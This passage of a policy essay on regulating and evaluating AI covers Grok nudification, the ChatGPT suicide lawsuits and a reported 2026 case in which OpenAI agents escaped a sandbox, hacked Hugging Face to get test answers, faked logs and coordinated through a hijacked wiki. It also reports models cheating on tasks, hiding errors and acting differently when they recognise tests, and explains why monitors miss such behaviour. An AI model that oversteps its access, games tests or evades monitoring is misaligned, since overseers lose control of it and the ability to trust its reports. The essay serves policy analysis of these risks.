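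The Commission now appears to read such reports critically. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes two other cases. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about e-commerce rather than information about Temu's own service. In preliminary findings, it also called Meta's assessment of risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". An assessment that omits an image generator altogether seems at least as weak.

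These duties apply only to the largest platforms, and much of the problem is elsewhere. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. They also found pages for 22 members that put a link to an undressing tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. They argue that EU rules take effect only after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images.

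### The ban on nudification apps

The Digital Omnibus added a new ban to the AI Act that applies to companies of any size. The text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using AI that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. It exempts material made with the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A companion provision covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

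Lawmakers agreed in May that the ban would cover three groups, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*:

- providers who sell AI for the purpose of making such images;
- providers whose AI lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them;
- deployers who use AI for that purpose.

The second group matters most for Grok, which has many other uses. A teenager who uses it at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image is probably outside the ban, because the Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*, excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law would have to cover that case.

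The wording may also exclude many of the images that caused the scandal. One typical prompt was "put her in a bikini", and a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't necessarily show her intimate parts. The Commission's draft guidelines may settle such cases, but they are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026), so companies have to comply before they can read the final version.

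*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. The published wording sets no maximum failure rate, so a provider would have to make its own case that its safeguards are adequate. Its testers could use photographs of consenting adults and ask for nudity directly, in slang, in several languages and through a series of small edits. They would need to repeat these tests on every version of the product, since X's January restrictions apparently did not apply to the Grok app.

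About 3,000 attempts without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, as with the asylum system in the earlier example. CCDH estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. If users made that many such requests, a failure rate of 0.1% would still produce 3,000 images. The provider would also want to show that it notices and blocks accounts that keep trying.

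Consent is harder to test, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to the edit. The simplest solution is to refuse all sexualised edits of real people. Possessing sexualised images of children is a crime in Britain, so testers there can't try to make some and count the successes. They could instead check that a filter recognises a child in an uploaded photograph and stops the request before the image model runs.

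AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decisions, argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when someone else gets around them. That seems fair for a company whose safeguards fail once in a million attempts. The principle is harder to apply to models that anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the safeguards, and the provider's test results then no longer describe the model in use. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover misuse of such models.

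Small foreign developers may ignore the ban. On the day it took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). App stores are probably easier to regulate than hundreds of websites.

### Would a test have prevented it?

Vergnolle thinks xAI deliberately "removed, or never built" safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. On this view, there is little to learn about evaluation from the episode, because it was already well known that image tools could undress people, and the company failed to take ordinary precautions.

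The evidence mostly supports this. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. X added technical restrictions 16 days after launching the feature, so the remedy did not depend on new research. Testing also can't restrain a company that regards the result as a selling point, and xAI had already advertised a "spicy" mode for its image and video generator.

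But X did carry out risk assessments, and it used them to report that the danger was under control. If those assessments had covered Grok, X would have had to record before the launch how often the tool undressed people, or omit a figure that any regulator could obtain with a few photographs. X might have gone ahead anyway, but the Commission would then have had a document showing that the company knew. Nearly a year later, the Commission and Ofcom are still gathering evidence about what X did to assess the risk.

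## Lawsuits over ChatGPT, suicide and delusion

The lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm to ChatGPT's own users, whereas Grok's images mostly hurt people who weren't using it. Families allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, and state governments allege that it reinforced delusions. No American regulator approves chatbots before they go on sale, so both rely on older laws on defective products and dishonest business practices.

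### Defect, foreseeability and warning

The EU AI Act requires some providers to assess a product before selling it. American product liability law mostly applies after an injury, when a court decides whether the maker should pay. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, relies on California's two tests for a defective design. A product fails the consumer-expectation test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It fails the risk-benefit test if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits.

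A maker must also warn people about dangers it knew of or could have known of given the science of the time. This gives companies a reason to test, because not testing is a poor defence if a competent test would have found the danger.

| Legal question | What Adam's parents allege | A test that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the product defective? | ChatGPT continued conversations about suicide, although it could refuse requests for copyrighted text | Long conversations with a simulated user in crisis, under the existing design and a stricter one |
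| Was the danger foreseeable? | OpenAI should have expected vulnerable teenagers to become dependent on ChatGPT | A count of users who show signs of crisis or dependence |
| Did the company warn users? | Parents did not know that the safeguards could weaken | A survey of what parents and teenagers think the safeguards do |

These rules apply only if ChatGPT is a product. A law firm's note, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, calls that question a central issue in the case. If a court decided ChatGPT was a service, the family would have to rely more on negligence, which requires proving that OpenAI was careless.

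Consumer protection law is mainly about whether a company treated its customers honestly and fairly. A state can generally sue without proving that the product caused a particular death.

### The families' suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his parents allege that by March 2025 he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. They allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death.

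The plaintiffs blame features that encourage attachment, such as flattery, human-like expressions of sympathy and a memory of earlier chats. They also blame a change in OpenAI's rules for the model. Until May 2024, the rules required it to refuse requests for self-harm content. Under the new rules, it had to offer crisis resources and let users feel heard, but could not "change or quit the conversation".

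The parents of Zane Shamblin make similar claims. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when it had not connected him to anyone. The *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the death of Alice Carrier, makes the same seven legal claims as the Raine suit. By February 2026, a court had coordinated several of these cases into one proceeding in California.

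An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was saddened by Adam's death and that its safeguards included directing people to helplines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). OpenAI later disputed the family's allegations in court papers, according to another law firm's note, *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The request is fair because the family's lawyers chose which of Adam's thousands of chats to quote. The lawyers will have to show that the alleged defects were a substantial factor in his death.

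### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states say this broke their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Their complaints also concern AI agents that hack, according to the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

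Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. The states could also build on Meta's recent agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that states should make rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. Six days before the states sued, the child safety group Common Sense Media called the product an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas of the group's tests (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

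### Why earlier tests missed the harm

OpenAI tested how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. The Raine family's lawyers point out that it scored 100% when each test apparently consisted of one message and one reply. It scored 73.5% on a newer set of conversations with several rounds.

The lawyers treat the difference as proof that the first test was unrealistic. It probably was, but the two scores can't show how much of the difference comes from the length of the conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company also made the new set harder on purpose, because recent models were getting nearly perfect scores on the old one.

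Still, a test that stops after one reply can't detect safeguards that weaken later. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but "after many messages" give an answer that went against its safeguards.

Long use is riskier even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply about self-harm has a 99% chance of being safe, and the replies are independent, a user who receives 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

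Emotional dependence is even harder to detect in a single reply. One offer to listen is harmless, but hundreds could help replace a teenager's friends. OpenAI had no established test for emotional dependence when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company said dependence was difficult to measure partly because it seemed to be uncommon.

Evaluations based on the other definitions of harm would not have detected these harms either. A discrimination audit compares groups, so a chatbot that endangered all teenagers equally would pass. Suicides in separate homes over many months would not count as a catastrophe under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* or California's law.

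Adam's parents reject as "a distraction" the explanation that long conversations are the main problem. They allege that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange, and they believe OpenAI should have kept the rule that required ChatGPT to refuse.

If they are right, longer tests could miss the defect too. OpenAI scores replies against its own policy, so a reply that keeps a suicidal user talking can pass if the policy allows it. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell such users that it is not human, that it cannot give the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust. But a blunt refusal could leave a lonely person without any help. A score for following the policy can't show which approach saves more lives.

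### OpenAI's measurements of October 2025

Two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave figures for three kinds of distress. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the definitions.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI counted among users | Possible signs of an emergency | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT |
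| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 0.03% |
| Replies that met OpenAI's policy, before and after an update to GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Reduction in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. For emotional reliance, the vaguest category, OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so ordinary fondness for the chatbot shouldn't count.

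OpenAI released the August version of GPT-5 without running the tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis or mania, and ran them later. The score of 27% from before the update shows that the model had a lot of room for improvement that OpenAI hadn't measured before release. The tests use deliberately difficult cases, so the score doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of real conversations.

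The counts of users are uncertain because the events are rare. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them, but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. Counting the flags would give 1,629 people, more than double the true figure. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

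Clinicians also disagreed about what a good reply looks like, reaching the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. If they considered half the replies bad, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 75% agreement would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

OpenAI also used the same definitions to train the model and to grade it, which weakens the automated scores. The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated test showed. But they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared two versions of GPT-5, so the difference could have causes other than grading.

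### Simulated users and long conversations

OpenAI then added mental health and emotional reliance to the tests it runs before each release. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that both new models did slightly worse on emotional reliance than their predecessors. OpenAI released them and promised to investigate.

Those tests typically used long conversations in which earlier models had already behaved badly, and scored how the new model continued. By August 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users that react to the model's replies, so those replies can make the conversation safer or more dangerous. The grader checks every reply instead of only the last.

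Tests with simulated users revealed a problem that the older self-harm test did not show. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares a new ChatGPT model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the previous one. The two models scored almost the same on the older test, 93.4% and 93.7%. With simulated users, the share of unsafe replies tripled, from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the new one.

OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that bad replies had not increased in trials with real users. This is weak reassurance if the trials were small, and OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 document that such trials have wide error bars. Suppose the old model gives a dangerous reply to 15 in every million users and the new one to 22. In a trial with a million users on each model, a difference that size could easily arise by chance.

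The score also counts replies rather than what happens to people, which is what families care about. If about 10% of the replies in 100 simulated 20-reply conversations are unsafe, they could make up the whole of ten conversations or appear twice in every conversation. Both patterns would produce the same score, though they might need different remedies.

Danger can also build up across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In tests across several conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI didn't publish the before-and-after scores, so the remaining failure rate is unclear.

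A privacy lawyer might object to these summaries, because a record that someone has been suicidal is very sensitive health data. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Testing whether the summaries prevent harm would not show whether keeping them is a justified interference with privacy.

In September 2026 OpenAI released an open benchmark, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI wrote that most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies, so the benchmark also covers matters such as everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, includes both this benchmark and the simulated users.

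Outside researchers have found problems with how people test chatbots for delusion. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface with the developer interface that automated tests normally use and found very different results. That difference supports the nonprofit's decision to repeat its election test on Claude's ordinary website.

In the chat interface, GPT-5 flattered users less and reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did, though updated models still showed substantial problems. The study also found that conversations with almost the same overall level of bad behaviour could develop very differently. For example, one chatbot might encourage a false belief early and then correct it, while another might start sensibly but encourage the belief more with every reply. The average could be the same for both, but the second user would probably be in more danger.

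### The evidence that a lawsuit can obtain

A lawsuit can show how a real product and a real person interacted over months. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation or notified his parents. The detector might have scored well on a benchmark for those 23 messages, and only a test of the whole system would reveal the alleged failure to act on them.

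Courts can also order a company to hand over internal documents and make its employees answer questions under oath. The family doesn't yet have proof of some of its most serious claims. It relies on press reports for the allegation that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event. It alleges only "on information and belief" that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises. Test plans and emails could confirm or refute both. Expert witnesses can then argue about whether a safer design was feasible and would have made a difference, and the other side can question them.

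A lawsuit comes too late to help the person who died. It also depends on relatives finding the chats, hiring a lawyer and being willing to relive the death in public. Someone who lost friends or a job after becoming dependent on a chatbot is much less likely to sue. If the parties settle, the most useful documents may never become public.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from publishing test results. The Raine family's lawyers took their comparison of GPT-4o's scores from OpenAI's system card, so another company might publish less. New York employers had a similar reason to keep poor bias audits private. The duty to warn about knowable dangers encourages disclosure, but only if plaintiffs can show what a company should have known.

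The lawsuits don't fully explain OpenAI's new tests. Nearly three weeks before the Raines sued, the company wrote that it was developing measurements of emotional dependency. But it also said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish its August post earlier than planned. Deaths and the publicity around them probably sped up the work, even if they didn't start it.

### Rates and individual deaths

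OpenAI calls conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". They are rare as a share of all use, but the 0.15% of users who show signs of danger each week amount to 1.2 million people. That figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails them. OpenAI reported that an update had cut bad replies in real self-harm conversations by about 65%, but didn't publish the starting rate. If 1% of the 1.2 million people had been getting a bad reply each week, the update would have reduced the number from 12,000 to 4,200. If the starting rate had been 5%, 21,000 people would still be getting one.

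A good reason to use rates is that a single case can't show whether a new model makes suicide more or less likely across all its users. With hundreds of millions of users, some people will die by suicide after using ChatGPT even if it has no effect on them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. His estimate doesn't measure how many deaths ChatGPT caused or how many people it may have helped.

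A rate per million users can improve without anyone becoming safer. If 20 people among 400 million users are seriously harmed, the rate is 0.05 per million. If the company gains another 400 million users who only use the product for help with spreadsheets, the rate halves, although the same 20 people are harmed. A rate among people in crisis would be more informative, but a family still could not learn from it why the product failed their child. Investigating one death can also uncover a fault that nobody had thought to count.

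California's two tests for a defective design allow for both views. Under the consumer-expectations test, an ordinary consumer would expect a message saying that a human is taking over to be true, so if the Shamblin family's allegation is correct, that message was a defect however rarely it appeared. It is much harder to decide whether ChatGPT should end or continue a conversation about suicide. Under the risk-benefit test, a court would want to know how people in crisis fare with each design, but OpenAI's published scores measure replies, not what happened to the people who read them.

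## The Hugging Face incident and the definition of reportable harm

The lawsuits over ChatGPT began after people had died. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computer systems, apparently without physically harming anyone. California and the European Union had already written rules for reporting serious AI incidents, but they may not have required OpenAI to report this one.

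On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models left that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, though nobody had instructed them to attack it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 agents had taken part.

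Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute had to disclose a similar incident in its cyber tests. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

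### What California requires companies to report

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind the law. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 was a way to collect evidence in the meantime, and the July break-in was the sort of evidence lawmakers needed.

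The law's main concept is "catastrophic risk". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
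- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The models in July arguably did both of the last two, but the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident.

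| Critical safety incident | What else must be true | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | It results in death or bodily injury | Doesn't qualify |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results | Doesn't qualify |
| A developer loses control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury | Doesn't qualify |
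| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit this, and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

The injury requirement has some odd results. If a foreign spy agency stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, OpenAI would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was injured.

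The legislature added this requirement late. In July 2025 the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk was 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators later lowered it to 50, but the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists several changes that weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Another removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030. For an event like the Hugging Face incident, the change to the incident categories mattered far more than the number of deaths.

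### Was the break-in reportable?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), both lawyers, find the answer less clear. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, they agree that the three categories requiring harm don't apply, and go through the conditions of the fourth.

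They were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because in July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In late August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an investigation that found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding, which came out after Snow had given his answer, makes deception much easier to argue.

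The exception for tests is also open to interpretation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. It covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment. The exception would be harder to apply to an Anthropic test that KQED describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, but it also found a way to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

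Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, because an intrusion with little financial damage is far less severe than mass casualties. But suppose that after July officials raised their estimate of the annual chance of an AI-driven cyber catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The estimated risk would be five times as high but still only half a percent. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", so lawyers could argue either way. Still, it would be strange if an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control gave officials no reason to raise their estimate.

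Even a mandatory report could have been very short. It must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public has no right to see the report, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so they leave the same doubt. Neither law was in force in July, since both take effect at the start of 2027.

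New York gives companies 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but a shorter deadline doesn't help if the event isn't reportable. Illinois may have a better remedy. Large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could ask about events that don't meet the legal definition.

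How much an auditor learns will depend on what the company is required to show them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days in June and July, though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report was still far more informative than anything SB 53 would have required, but they could write it only because OpenAI chose to give them access.

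Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener may be right, but nobody can test how companies and officials would have applied it.

### The EU's exemption for testing

Whether the EU AI Act required the break-in to be reported depends mainly on whether the model had been released. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters notes that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules.

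That fits the prototype better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* calls Sol OpenAI's flagship and says developers ranked it on a coding leaderboard that month. If Sol was already on the market, OpenAI arguably had a duty to report what Sol had done. The company could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards, or that the prototype was mainly responsible. A rule about "the model" is awkward to apply when hundreds of agents running on different models work together.

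OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to assess both loss of control and cyber offence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, called the break-in a warning shot about both risks. But the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August, and the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

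### A report about a German wiki

OpenAI did send the EU an incident report, but about a much milder event. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the filing.

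A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay", and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before they said anything publicly.

It is also unclear which obligation OpenAI was meeting. The Code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody had stolen anything from the wiki, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI may have interpreted its duties broadly, or it may have filed the report to be safe after the criticism in July. Either way, the filing doesn't settle whether another company would have to report a similar incident.

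### A condition without an injury

A driver whose brakes fail on an empty road has lost control of the car, even if it rolls to a stop without hitting anything. The failure matters because of what could happen next time. People can likewise lose control of an AI model without anyone being injured, because injury is only one possible result of losing control.

California's definition of an incident mostly requires that someone has already been injured. If one loss of control in 1,000 injured somebody, there would be a 90% chance that the first 100 hurt nobody and that the state received no reports of them under the injury categories. Those records would look the same as if no model had ever lost control, and the first report could concern a disaster.

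OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, before the break-in. Its staff later found that agents in separate tests were sharing their work through a message board, and they removed the board. According to Küsters, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the renewed cooperation eventually led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Nothing before the break-in had hurt anyone. If California had required a report within 15 days of such a discovery, the state might have known about the problem before the break-in. It might not have used the information well, but Hugging Face would at least have had a chance of a warning.

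A law triggered by release can also miss models used only inside the company. These are usually more capable than the models available to the public, and companies sometimes run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in July. SB 53 covers internal models better than the EU rules do. Its duty to report incidents includes unreleased frontier models, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the summary covers only what the company chose to assess. In its compliance document from before the break-in, OpenAI said it applied its process for assessing and reducing risk to released models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

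Some older laws apply before anyone is injured. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, whether or not a thief has used the data yet. That follows from a rights-based definition of harm, since the exposure itself violates someone's privacy. But in this case the duty would fall on Hugging Face, the victim. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have committed a crime under American computer fraud law. Criminal liability generally requires that a person meant to break in, and it's possible that no one at OpenAI did.

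There is a decent case for requiring some injury before an incident must be reported. A death is easy to recognise, but companies and officials could argue for months about whether a model had "evaded control". A broad rule could also overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports, such as one for each time Anthropic's model worked around a broken permission check.

A law could avoid this by setting different reporting rules for different events. Arnold and Llerena suggest fast reports for the few most severe incidents and periodic ones for the rest, with the company's name removed where appropriate. They would base the duty to report on how much an event could change officials' understanding of the risks. That would easily have covered the July incident, but "surprising" is also hard to define in a statute, and Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to refine the rules as they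 learn. A simpler rule might require a report whenever a model enters a system its developer had no permission to use. That rule would not cover the promotion agent that opened employees' medical records, because the employer had given it access to the system. Privacy law would still have to deal with that case.

### How to measure loss of control before anyone is hurt

Capability tests measure whether a model could escape or avoid monitoring if it tried. The British institute's tests of self-copying and sandbox escape are examples, and OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend mainly on such abilities. The test OpenAI was running in July measured hacking, a closely related ability. It showed what the models could do, but OpenAI had not intended it to involve another company.

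Propensity tests measure how often a model oversteps its limits when it has the chance. A few months before the break-in, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recall. One model that was supposed to update a web app made a fake version, took a screenshot of it and left the task undone. This harmed nobody, but the models in July did something similar on a much larger scale when they looked for a way to get the right answers without solving the problems.

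Near misses are the third kind of evidence. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for disclosing unexpected or worrying behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The six cases involved unreleased models that, for example, hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). SB 53 would probably not have required any of these reports, since it generally requires one only when there is an injury or a greater risk of catastrophe.

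A count of near misses is hard to interpret. If one company reports 40 and another reports 4, the second may have safer models, weaker monitoring or more cautious lawyers. KQED asked how often models had gone wrong at companies that decided not to mention it, and nobody outside those companies can answer. Voluntary reporting also penalises the companies that do it, because they attract the most scrutiny.

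Companies can't report what they don't notice either. OpenAI's monitoring failed to reveal that its agents were cooperating. Staff learned of this roughly two months later, through an unrelated outage, according to Küsters. The agents apparently acknowledged in parts of their written reasoning that what they were doing was illegitimate, but this evidence was hard to find among millions of records. As with ChatGPT users in crisis, the cases are so rare that false alarms can outnumber real ones. If 100 in a million agent runs go out of bounds, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and staff would soon stop taking its alerts seriously.

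Staged tests avoid this problem because the testers know where to look. But a model that recognises a test can look safer than it is. For example, a model might overstep its limits 5% of the time when it treats a task as real, and 0.1% of the time when it treats it as a likely test. If it treats 90% of staged scenarios as likely tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.59%, about an eighth of the rate in real work. If the next version behaves the same way but treats 99% of staged scenarios as likely tests, the measured rate falls to 0.15%. The company could then announce a fourfold improvement even though the model had only become better at recognising tests.

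In July, the models didn't become cautious when they suspected they were being tested. OpenAI believes they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, so the aim of scoring well seems to have led them to break in. A model may therefore behave better than usual if it expects its conduct to be checked, but worse if it expects only its score to be checked. Near misses in ordinary work are valuable because they aren't staged. SB 53's exception for tests designed to elicit deception makes sense for the same reason, as long as officials don't apply it to every test.

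### Security failure or loss of control?

A sceptic could blame the incident on poor security. OpenAI told its models to hack, turned off safeguards against hacking, and put them in an environment with a flaw that let them escape. Arnold and Llerena mention that the models may have "simply used all available means" of solving the task. On this view, the models pursued the task too thoroughly, and the remedy is a better-built test environment. OpenAI called the break-in a "security incident" in its announcement.

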